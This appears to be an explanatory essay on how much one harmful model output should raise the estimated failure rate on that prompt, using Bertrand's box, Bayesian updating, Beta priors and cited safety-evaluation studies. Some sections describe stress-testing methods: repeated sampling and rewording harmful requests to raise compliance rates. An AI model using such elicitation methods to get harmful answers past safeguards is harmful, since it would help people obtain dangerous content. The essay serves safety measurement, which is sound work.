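# How much one harmful output should raise the estimated failure rate on the same prompt

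## What a failure rate on one prompt means

A large language model is a program that reads text, called a prompt, and continues it. It can answer the same prompt differently each time. Developers and outside testers check models for safety by sending prompts and looking for harmful answers, such as working instructions for a crime. Suppose a tester sends a prompt once and gets a harmful answer. The model can evidently fail on that prompt, but it might fail every time, one time in ten or one time in a million, and those rates call for very different responses. The tester can use statistics to work out how much the one failure should change the estimated failure rate, provided they know something about how the model responds to other prompts and how this failure was found.

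### Why the answers differ

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A different pick near the start can therefore lead to an entirely different answer, so the same model might refuse in a run that opens with an apology and comply in one that opens with a heading.

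A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate words. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG* gives an example with three candidate words, which have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order of the words never changes. But if the least likely word began a harmful answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut that word's chance from 9% to under 2%.

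The random picks come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Using the same seed should give the same picks and so the same answer, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs from a fixed seed. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different scores, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

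Models differ in how consistently they repeat a response at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to several small open models, five times each at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B returned identical text all five times for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Outside testers can't always choose these settings. Anthropic accepts only a temperature of 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone testing those models through its interface has to measure failure rates at that temperature.

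### The rate on one prompt and the average over many

A sample, or draw, is one answer that the model generates to a prompt. The judge is the person, classifier or other model that decides whether a sample is harmful. A flag is the judge's verdict that a sample is harmful, and it may be wrong.

The prompt failure rate, p, is the share of outputs that would be harmful if a tester sampled one prompt indefinitely under fixed settings. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) models each answer as a separate toss of a biased coin, with the chance of failure fixed by the model, the prompt and the temperature.

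The failure rate p also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge that graded answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same model and prompt could have a higher p.

The settings must be fixed because changing them can change the failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature merely to make results steadier, because doing so alters what the test measures. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single token, true or false, and one of the two answers counts as a failure. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more probable answer, so a 40% failure rate at temperature 1 becomes 0%, and a 60% failure rate becomes 100%.

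The average failure rate also doesn't consistently rise or fall with temperature. Broadwater's overall failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1. But Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1, and suspects this was just because the text had become less coherent. So p measured at one temperature is poor evidence about p at another.

The average failure rate, μ, is the mean of p over a stated population of prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The score on one question is then the question's own mean plus a random deviation. If a harmful answer scores 1 and a safe one 0, the question's own mean is p, and the population mean is μ. The population has to be stated because μ depends on it. A model can have a low μ over everyday office requests and a high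 μ over requests for help with fraud.

A tester who wants to estimate p for a particular prompt needs more samples from that prompt, while one who wants to estimate μ needs more prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between a model's answers to one question from the variation between questions. Drawing more samples from the same prompts averages away only the variation between answers. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. More repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

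### Three questions that one failure raises

People who see a harmful sample tend to ask one of these, often without saying which:

- How often does this prompt fail? The answer is p.
- How often does the model fail across prompts? The answer is μ, for some stated population.
- Can the model fail in this way at all?

One confirmed harmful sample shows only that the model can fail, and no number of safe answers afterwards changes that. Sometimes this is all anyone needs to know, for instance when a developer has said that a model never does a certain thing.

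Knowing that a model can fail on a prompt tells us much less about how often it fails than it seems to. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. With one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The figure was 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the lowest of the five. With that much sampling, some of these models fail at least once on most requests, but a model that can fail on a request may do so half the time or once in several thousand tries.

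Very small rates still matter to a company with many users. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the company should expect about one harmful answer a day. Broadwater argues that the frequency of failures matters most in deployment, since some will always occur. That seems right for most products, but less so where a single failure would be catastrophic.

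One failure barely changes μ, the average failure rate across prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts with one sample each, one more harmful answer raises the measured average by 0.1 percentage points.

### Two tempting readings

With a single sample, the measured failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. If the output is harmful, the measured rate is 100%, but treating that as p assumes that the model always answers a given prompt in the same way, so that every prompt fails either always or never. By the same rule, one harmless answer would mean that a prompt is perfectly safe, which few people would accept.

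Larsen's data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across five runs at temperature 1, with only the seed changing, 12.6% to 23.6% of requests got different labels, depending on the model. Some of those differences come from inconsistent judging, but five runs will also usually miss rare failures. So the share of prompts with a p strictly between 0% and 100% is probably higher than these figures suggest.

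The opposite reading is that the failure was bad luck and nothing has changed, because the benchmark average is still low. This would also be right if every prompt failed at the same rate and the tester already knew that rate. The tester would then learn nothing from the failure, just as someone who rolls a six learns nothing about a die they already know is fair.

However, failure rates vary between prompts. In Larsen's tests, most requests were consistently refused, but one request for harmful instructions got full compliance in 8 of 20 runs. When rates differ that much, a harmful sample makes it more likely that the prompt is one that fails often. People who say nothing has changed are right about μ, but μ describes the model, and the question is about the prompt.

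The 100% reading is exact if prompts' failure rates differ as much as possible, and the no-change reading is exact if they don't differ at all. Real sets of prompts lie somewhere in between, so the estimate should be between no change and 100%.

### Counting the cases

Bayes' rule is the standard way to find where in between the answer lies. For now, it only requires counting. We list all the cases that were possible beforehand, keep the ones that would have produced what we observed, and see what they have in common.

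Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 90 fail on 10% of samples and the other 10 fail on 90%, for an average failure rate of 18%. A tester picks one prompt at random, without knowing which group it belongs to, and draws one sample, which is harmful. If the tester had drawn one sample from each of the 100 prompts, about 9 harmful samples would have come from the 90 low-failure prompts and about 9 from the 10 high-failure prompts. The harmful sample therefore raises the chance that the tester picked a high-failure prompt from 10% to 50%.

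The prior is the belief about the failure rate p before seeing the harmful output, and the posterior is the belief afterward. Both are distributions, which spread belief over several possible values of p. Here the prior gives a 90% chance that p is 10% and a 10% chance that p is 90%. The posterior gives each value a 50% chance. The estimate of p, which is its average value, rises from 18% under the prior to 50% under the posterior.

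Well-trained models usually fail less often than that, so a more lopsided example is more useful. If a model fails on 0.1% of samples for 990 out of 1,000 prompts, and on 50% of samples for the other 10, its average failure rate μ is 0.599%, or about 0.6%. The model looks fairly safe to someone who sees only that average.

A tester picks one of the 1,000 prompts at random and draws a single sample, which the judge correctly flags as harmful. The prompt's true failure rate p is either 0.1% or 50%, and the prompt's wording doesn't show which. It can't be 100%, or 0.6%, which is only the average across the set. How likely is it that this is one of the ten bad prompts, and how likely is the next sample from it to be harmful?

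## Bertrand's box and the formula for updating

The question about the ten bad prompts has the same structure as a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Three identical-looking boxes each have two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has one of each. Someone picks a box at random, opens one of its drawers at random and finds a gold coin. What is the chance that the other drawer also holds a gold coin?

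### Counting coins instead of boxes

The right answer is 2/3, but 1/2 is tempting because the gold coin rules out the all-silver box, and only one of the two remaining boxes has a second gold coin. In 1982 the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk reported that, of 53 students who had tried an equivalent puzzle with coloured cards, 35 answered 1/2 and only three answered 2/3.

The two remaining boxes were equally likely before anyone opened a drawer, but seeing a gold coin makes the all-gold box more likely, because it shows gold every time and the mixed box does so only half the time. The French mathematician Émile Borel later solved the puzzle by counting coins, in a passage reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand’s Box Paradox*. There are three gold coins, and the one in the open drawer is equally likely to be any of them. Two of the three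 share a box with another gold coin, so the probability that the other drawer also holds gold is 2/3.

Bertrand himself asked instead for the chance that the box is the mixed one, which is 1/3, and he illustrated this by imagining 100 boxes of each kind. If someone opens one drawer in each box, all 100 boxes with two gold coins show gold, and so do about 50 of the mixed ones. So 100 of the about 150 visible gold coins come from a box whose other coin is also gold.

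He also gave a quicker argument. The chance of having picked the mixed box is 1/3 at the start, and opening a drawer can't raise it to 1/2. Downey (2024), in *Bertrand’s Boxes*, objects that opening a drawer can change this chance, although it doesn't in this case. In his variant, each box has three drawers, and the mixed box holds two gold coins and one silver. Finding gold then raises the chance of the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5.

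This seems a little hard on Bertrand, because his argument works for his own boxes. Gold and silver are interchangeable there, so seeing either metal would have to change the chance of a matching pair by the same amount. If that chance were sure to rise whichever metal we saw, it would have been too low to begin with. Prompts lack this symmetry because harmful answers are usually much rarer than safe ones, so we have to do what Downey recommends and ask how likely each kind of prompt was to produce what we saw.

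### Putting the coin back

In the language model version of the puzzle, each box is a prompt and each gold coin is a harmful answer. The prompt failure rate p is then 100% for the all-gold box, 50% for the mixed box and 0% for the all-silver box.

Borel's question is about the other coin in the box, which in the mixed box must be silver once the gold one is out. However, a model that fails on half of all samples from a prompt still has a 50% chance of failing on the next sample after it has just failed. To match this with coins, we would sample with replacement, which means putting the coin back, choosing a drawer of the same box at random again, and checking whether that coin is gold.

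The box is all gold with probability 2/3, and the redraw is then certain to be gold. The box is mixed with probability 1/3, and the redraw is then gold half the time. The overall probability that the redraw is gold is therefore 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

So the chance that this prompt always fails is 2/3, and the chance that its next sample is harmful is 5/6. A tester estimating p needs the 5/6, because the chance that the next sample is harmful equals the posterior mean of p. Before the first draw, this estimate was 1/2. These figures assume that the person opened a drawer at random and did not search the box for a gold coin.

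### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any population of prompts. Suppose a tester picks a prompt at random and draws two samples from it, and that the samples are independent given p, meaning that once p is fixed, the outcome of one has no effect on the other.

For a prompt with failure rate p, the chance that both samples are harmful is p × p. Averaged over all the prompts, this is E[p²], where E stands for the average over the population. The chance that the first sample is harmful is E[p], which is the average failure rate μ. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the second sample is harmful when the first one was:

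estimate after one failure = E[p²] / E[p]

The spread between prompts is the variance σ², which equals E[p²] − μ². Replacing E[p²] with μ² + σ² gives

estimate after one failure = μ + σ²/μ

It is often easier to work with the within-prompt correlation, ρ. The covariance between the two outcomes is E[p²] − μ², which is σ² again, and the variance of a single harmful-or-safe outcome is μ(1 − μ). The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so ρ = σ²/(μ(1 − μ)). It follows that σ²/μ = ρ(1 − μ), and

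estimate after one failure = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

In words, the estimate starts at μ and moves a fraction ρ of the way to 100%.

We can check this on the boxes. Their failure rates are 1, 1/2 and 0, so μ = 1/2 and E[p²] = (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 5/12. The variance is 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6, and ρ = (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3. The formula gives 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, as before. (It is a coincidence that ρ equals Borel's answer.)

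If all prompts fail at the same rate, σ² and ρ are 0 and the estimate stays at μ. If every prompt fails either always or never, then p² = p, so E[p²] = E[p] and a prompt that has failed once is certain to fail again. These are the two tempting readings from the previous section.

Weighting each prompt by its failure rate is an example of size bias. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size Bias for One and All*, introduce the idea with people waiting for a bus. Someone who arrives at an arbitrary moment is more likely to land in a long gap between buses than a short one, so the gaps passengers experience are longer on average than gaps in general. In the same way, a harmful sample is more likely to come from a prompt that fails often. Arratia and colleagues show that this kind of weighting never makes large values less likely, so after one failure on a randomly drawn sample, the chance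 that p exceeds any given level, whether 1% or 50%, either rises or stays the same.

### Ten bad prompts in a thousand

In the previous section's example, 990 prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 10 fail on 50%. Sampling each of the 1,000 prompts once would produce an average of 0.99 harmful answers from the 990 and 5 from the 10, or 5.99 in all. So if a tester picks a prompt at random, samples it once and gets a harmful answer, the chance that the prompt is one of the 10 that fail half the time is 5/5.99, or about 83%.

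One harmful answer raises the estimated failure rate from 0.6% to about 42% (0.835 × 50% + 0.165 × 0.1%), a factor of about 70. The general formula gives the same result, with ρ at about 0.41.

This is a big jump because a harmful answer is 500 times as likely from a bad prompt as from a good one. Before the sample, the odds that the prompt was bad were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 500 makes them about 5 to 1. A tester who says "only 1% of prompts are bad, so this one is probably fine" ignores the factor of 500. Saying "it is either good or bad, so the chance is 50%" is the same mistake as answering 1/2 to Bertrand's puzzle.

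The tester should put the chance that the next sample fails at 42%. But no prompt in the set fails 42% of the time, so the tester should expect further sampling to show a failure rate near 50% or near 0.1%.

After a safe answer, the estimate would instead be μ(1 − ρ), which here is 0.35%. A failure raises the estimate by about 41 percentage points, while a safe answer lowers it by about a quarter of a point. These changes balance out on average because safe answers are so much more common.

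The result depends heavily on how the failures are distributed. The table compares this set with three others that have almost the same average.

| Set of 1,000 prompts | Average failure rate, μ | Within-prompt correlation, ρ | Estimate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail on 0.6% of samples | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 900 fail on 0.1%, 100 fail on 5% | 0.6% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 990 fail on 0.1%, 10 fail on 50% | 0.6% | 0.41 | 42% |
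| 994 never fail, 6 always fail | 0.6% | 1 | 100% |

In the set with 100 prompts at 5%, the chance that the failing prompt is one of the worse ones is 85%, slightly higher than in the running example. But the estimated failure rate only reaches 4%, because even the worse prompts fail just 5% of the time. Knowing that a prompt probably belongs to the worse group doesn't help much unless the tester also knows how often that group fails.

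A test with one sample per prompt would find about six failures in each of these four sets, so its result can't show which row of the table applies. A published benchmark average normally estimates only μ. Estimating ρ requires at least two samples from many of the prompts; otherwise, its value has to be assumed.

Prompts that never fail don't affect the estimate after a failure, since they can't have produced it. If a developer added 9,000 such prompts to the set in the running example, the average failure rate μ would fall from 0.6% to 0.06%. But E[p²] would also fall tenfold, so one failure on a randomly chosen prompt would still raise the estimate to 42%.

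### When the failure rates follow a Beta distribution

Testers rarely know the failure rates in a population as exactly as in these examples, so they often describe them with a smooth curve. The usual choice for a rate between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Its two parameters act like counts of harmful and safe samples already seen, although they don't have to be whole numbers. The mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, larger parameters mean the rates vary less.

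Updating a Beta distribution only takes addition. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the standard rule: after k failures in n samples, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k). One failure in one sample therefore gives Beta(α + 1, β), with a mean of

(α + 1) / (α + β + 1)

The same formula describes an urn with α red balls and β white balls, from which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After a red draw, the chance of drawing red again is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). For a given proportion of red balls, the extra ball raises this chance less when the urn holds more balls.

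The Beta result is a special case of the general formula, with ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. Those values give a mean of 9%, which one failure would raise to 26%. If α and β were both a hundred times larger, the mean would still start at 9%, but one failure would raise it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

A tester can estimate α and β from data. Feng and colleagues repeatedly attempted each request in a set of harmful requests, counted the successes for each, and chose the α and β that made those counts most probable. They warn that the fitted values are specific to that set of requests and testing procedure, and may change if the requests do.

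A Beta distribution can also give the right estimate for the next sample and the wrong picture of the prompt. To match the mean and spread in the running example, α has to be about 0.0085 and β about 1.41. One failure then raises the estimate to 42%, the correct value. But the updated distribution gives only about a 1% chance that p is below 1%, while the true chance that this is one of the good prompts, with p at 0.1%, is 17%. The tester can calculate the chance that the next sample is harmful from μ and ρ alone, but also needs the shape of the distribution to calculate the chance that the prompt is nearly harmless.

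### Default priors after one failure

Someone who knows nothing about other prompts might use a default prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. After one failure in one sample, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 2/3 and the Jeffreys prior gives 3/4.

Other testers report a confidence interval, which doesn't require a prior. For one failure in one sample, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. It starts at 2.5% because it excludes failure rates that would produce a harmful answer less than 2.5% of the time. The more familiar interval, based on the central limit theorem, shrinks to a single point at 100% because one result shows no variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this kind of problem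 as one reason not to use that interval on small tests.

The exact interval reflects how little one sample shows, but people can easily misread it. In the running example, 17% of harmful answers come from prompts whose failure rate is 0.1%, well below the bottom of the interval. A 95% interval can miss this often because the 95% refers to all samples, including the safe ones. A prompt that fails 0.1% of the time gives a safe answer on 999 samples out of 1,000, and the interval for a safe answer runs from 0% to 97.5%, which contains 0.1%. Someone who computes the interval only after a failure sees only the misses for these prompts.

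A more basic problem with the uniform prior is that its mean is 50%, so a tester who uses it expects half of all outputs to be harmful before seeing any. This is far too high for a well-trained model and a typical prompt. After one safe answer the estimate is still 33%, and it takes 165 safe answers in a row from the same prompt to bring it down to 0.6%, the true average in the running example. The Jeffreys prior also has a mean of 50%, so the estimate of 2/3 or 3/4 after one failure comes mostly from the choice of prior. Both estimates are moderately above the 42% in the running example, but they are more than 15 times the right answer of 4% for the set with 100 prompts at 5%.

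Researchers who evaluate models with Bayesian methods use these priors, but mostly for other purposes. Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform prior on a model's overall success rate on a benchmark because they want the error bars to depend only on the results. They also note that people often see informative priors as arbitrary. A uniform prior is reasonable with 100 questions because it counts for about as much as two extra answers, but with a single sample it outweighs the data.

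*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate uniform prior on each question to rank models on competition mathematics problems. The prior pulls every model's score towards the middle by the same rule, so the ranking is the same as with average accuracy. A poor prior can't do much harm when only the order matters, but it matters more here because we want to estimate the failure rate itself.

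Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also give each prompt its own default prior. They use the uniform prior when a judge compares answers from two models, where a starting estimate of 50% seems natural. Their test of whether a model refuses harmful requests is close to the problem here. For that test they use Beta(0.5, 0.5), because they expect a model to refuse a given request either nearly always or nearly never. That prior captures the wide spread between prompts, but it treats the two extremes as equally likely.

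Kher and colleagues usually draw many samples per prompt, so the prior has little influence on their main results. To see what happens with fewer samples, they used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and estimated how many of them GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The raw counts from the full data gave 95 requests. They then tried five priors, all with a mean of 50%. With five samples per request, the average error was about 60 requests larger under the worst prior than under the best. The prior will have even more influence with a single sample.

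A better prior comes from results on similar prompts or on related models. Hariri and colleagues simulated using an older model's results on each question as a prior for its successor. A few old results per question made the early rankings more accurate, but too many made the rankings worse once the new model's results had come in, because the old results outweighed them. The same presumably applies to failure rates, so an older version's record on a prompt is useful but should count for less than the same number of samples from the current model.

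### Why the estimate for the model moves less

So far the tester has known μ exactly. In practice they will be unsure of it, and the harmful answer is evidence about μ as well as about p.

The same formula updates the estimates of μ, the model's average failure rate across prompts, and p, the failure rate on this prompt. Let m be the tester's current estimate of μ, and let τ² be the variance of their belief about it. A randomly chosen prompt produces a harmful sample with probability μ, so one failure raises the estimate of μ by τ²/m. It raises the estimate of p by (τ² + σ²)/m, where σ² is the variance in failure rate between prompts, averaged over the possible values of μ. The estimate of p rises more because the failure is evidence both that the model fails more often than the tester thought and that this prompt is worse than the model's average.

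How much larger it is depends on how much testing has already happened. Suppose a tester has sampled 1,000 prompts once each and seen six failures, so their belief about μ is roughly Beta(6, 994). They then try a new prompt and get a harmful answer. Their estimate of μ rises from 0.6% to 7/1,001, or about 0.7%. If failure rates vary as much as in the running example, their estimate of the new prompt's failure rate rises to about 42%. The estimate of μ changes little because the 1,000 earlier results are direct evidence about it. None of those results came from the new prompt, so they are much weaker evidence about its failure rate.

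The gap can be much smaller for an untested model. If all its prompts have the same failure rate, σ² is zero, and a failure raises both estimates by the same amount.

Bowyer and colleagues use a model with these two levels for tests in which several questions share a passage of text. The overall success rate has a uniform prior. Each passage has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall one, and a parameter, d, controls how close together the passages' rates are. In their simulations, only this method's intervals contained the true overall rate as often as they should at every sample size.

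The same structure suits repeated sampling, with a prompt in place of the passage and its samples in place of the questions. The uniform prior is on the overall rate, where it has little effect because every prompt in the test helps to estimate that rate. The within-prompt correlation is 1/(d + 1). For a model with an overall failure rate of 0.6%, one harmful answer raises the estimate for that prompt to about 50% if d is 1, but only to 1.6% if d is 100.

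## How widely failure rates differ between prompts

For a model with an average failure rate of 0.6%, the estimate after one failure can be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%, depending on how much failure rates differ between prompts. A tester can measure this variation with a few extra samples. Published experiments also give a rough idea of its size, although most were designed to measure something else.

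### Measuring the spread with two samples

One sample per prompt estimates only μ, but a second sample can reveal the spread. Among the prompts whose first sample failed, the share whose second sample also fails directly estimates E[p²]/E[p], which is the estimate after one failure. The tester doesn't need to assume a Beta distribution or any other shape. In the running example, where 10 prompts in 1,000 fail half the time and the rest fail on 0.1% of samples, the first round produces about six failures. If the tester samples those six prompts again, about 2.5 fail again on average, or 42%. The set with 100 prompts at 5% also produces about six first failures, but only about 0.25 fail again on average.

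This test takes few extra samples, because only the prompts that failed need a second one. But six prompts are very few, and with one more sample from each, the standard error on the 42% is about 20 percentage points. Drawing 20 more samples from each of the six would reduce it to about 9 points. Sampling them further would hardly help, because the remaining error comes from which prompts happened to fail. Starting with 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would reduce the error to about 6 points, even with only one more sample from each prompt that failed.

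A tester who already has n samples from every prompt can use all of them. If k of the n samples from a prompt were harmful, then k(k − 1) of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of samples consist of two harmful ones. Any given pair is harmful twice with probability p², so the share of such pairs is an unbiased estimate of p² for that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives

estimate of E[p²] = average of k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

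and dividing this by the overall failure rate gives the estimate after one failure. A prompt that failed on 8 of 20 samples contributes 56/380, or 14.7%, and a prompt that failed once contributes nothing.

Squaring the observed rate, which gives 16% for 8 failures in 20 samples, overestimates the square of the true rate by p(1 − p)/n on average, where p is the prompt's true failure rate and n is the number of samples. This happens because the observed rates vary through sampling luck as well as real differences between prompts. If every prompt had a true failure rate of 10% and the tester drew five samples from each, squaring the observed rates would put the estimate after one failure at about 28% instead of the correct 10%.

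Published results sometimes allow the same calculation without per-prompt data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar counting method to estimate the any-of-k rate, the share of prompts with at least one harmful sample among k. For k = 2 this rate equals 2μ − E[p²], so the estimate after one failure is 2 minus the ratio of the any-of-2 rate to μ. In the running example, the any-of-2 rate is 0.948% and μ is 0.599%, so the estimate is again 42%.

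### Ten thousand samples per request

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests, and the table gives each model's share of requests with a harmful answer. For three of the models, they also drew 100 samples per request on a subset of 100 requests.

| Model | Most likely tokens, one answer | At least one in 100 samples | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | – | 99.5% |
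| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | – | 17.9% |

These columns give a rough picture of how p varies. A prompt with a p of 1% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 samples, and a prompt with a p of 0.01% has the same chance in 10,000 samples. So for Llama-3.1-8B, about a tenth of the requests seem to have a p above 1%, some 60% lie between 0.01% and 1%, and a quarter lie below 0.01%. For Phi-4, nearly three quarters lie below 0.01%. One model's failure rates on one benchmark therefore span at least two orders of magnitude, and probably many more.

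The ranking of the models also changes with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in 100 samples, but on more in 10,000. So two models with similar averages can have quite different distributions of per-prompt failure rates, and a spread measured on one model may be wrong for another.

These results are much more informative about rare failures than about frequent ones, but the estimate after one failure depends mostly on the frequent ones. Suppose that, for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, 30 of the 313 requests fail on 2% of samples, 278 fail on 0.05%, and the remaining five fail much more often. One failure on a random request raises the estimate to 39% if those five fail on half of samples, but only to 5% if they fail on 10%. The any-of-100 and any-of-10,000 rates would be almost the same in both cases.

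### Rewording a request

So far, a prompt has meant one exact text. Angell and colleagues also tested rewordings that mostly kept the meaning. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated p for every version with a method designed for rare failures.

For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For the same request, the estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% on Phi-4, and from one in 5,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B.

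These comparisons exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording because they use the worst of 25 alternatives. Some rewordings are also milder than the originals, asking about monitoring people, for instance, instead of spying on them. And a rate of one in eight million is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling. But sampling did confirm that wording matters. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

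Two wordings of a request should therefore count as two prompts, each with its own p. A failure on one wording is still evidence about the other, but weaker evidence. To find out how much weaker, let m be a request's average failure rate over all the ways of wording it. If the tester picks a request and a wording at random and sees a failure, the chance that a fresh random wording of the same request also fails is

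estimate for a new wording = E[m²] / E[m]

This is the formula from Bertrand's boxes, applied to whole requests instead of prompts. Averaging over the wordings of a request removes some of the differences in failure rate, so the resulting estimate is never higher than the estimate for the original prompt.

One failure can raise the estimate for the same text much more than for a new wording of the same request. Suppose 5% of requests are fragile, meaning that a fifth of their wordings fail half the time, and that every other wording of every request fails on 0.1% of samples. One prompt in 100 then fails half the time, as in the running example, and one failure raises the estimate for the same text to 42%. The estimate for a new wording rises only to 8.5%, which is still 14 times the average of 0.6%. A developer who tests a paraphrase instead of rerunning the exact text is measuring a different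 failure rate, and will often find a much lower one.

The distribution of p may still be stable enough to carry over to new prompts from the same source. Angell and colleagues used the estimated rates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the worst of a given number of prompts from the other 70% was to have a p above a given value. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because a random split of the rewordings would leave most requests with versions on both sides. Predicting rates for wholly new requests would be harder.

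### Twenty answers at mixed temperatures

Larsen took fewer samples per request but used more requests, and his results allow a rough calculation of the estimated failure rate after one failure. Each of his four models, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered all 876 requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. All 20 answers got the same label for 82% of requests with Gemma 3 12B, and for 72% to 74% with the other three models. Even 20 answers can miss rare failures, since a prompt that fails on 5% of samples has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 20 answers.

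If only full compliance counts as a failure, 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model had at least one failure. For each of these 454, Larsen calculated how many tries it would take on average to get a failure. The median was two, which corresponds to at least 10 failures in 20 tries for half of them. For 69%, it was five or fewer, which corresponds to at least four failures in 20. These figures put the average failure rate over all the pairings between 4% and 8%. From the same figures, the formula that counts pairs of harmful samples gives an estimated failure rate of at least 39% after one failure.

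For these models and requests, one failure multiplied the estimate by at least about five. This is good evidence that failure rates vary widely between prompts, but the factor of five needs some care to interpret. The 20 answers mix four temperatures, so they come from up to four different failure rates per prompt, and the 39% applies to someone who picks one of the 20 configurations at random. The figure also combines four models, so part of the increase comes from differences between models.

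Much of the instability was in requests about copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models fully complied with the copyright requests 46% of the time. Larsen suggests that the models don't clearly classify reproducing copyrighted text as harmful or harmless, which seems plausible.

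This matters for choosing the population. In a test set that mixes copyright requests with self-harm requests, failure rates vary widely, and a failure on an unidentified prompt would raise the estimate a lot, partly because the prompt would probably be about copyright. But testers can read their prompts, so they should start from the average for that kind of request. For copyright requests that average is near 46%, and testers learn less from one failure. The average for self-harm requests is much lower, and the spread among copyright requests is a poor guide to how far a failure should raise it.

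Other features of a request also helped predict instability. Requests with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable, and requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable. Given one stable and one unstable request, a simple classifier using only features such as length and word choice identified the unstable one 73% of the time. Some of the spread can therefore be predicted without sampling, though most of it probably can't.

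#### How often one sample matches the majority

Larsen also measured how often a single answer gets the same label as the majority of answers to that request. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge model, the labels matched 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. With the temperature fixed, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer was one of those used to determine the majority.

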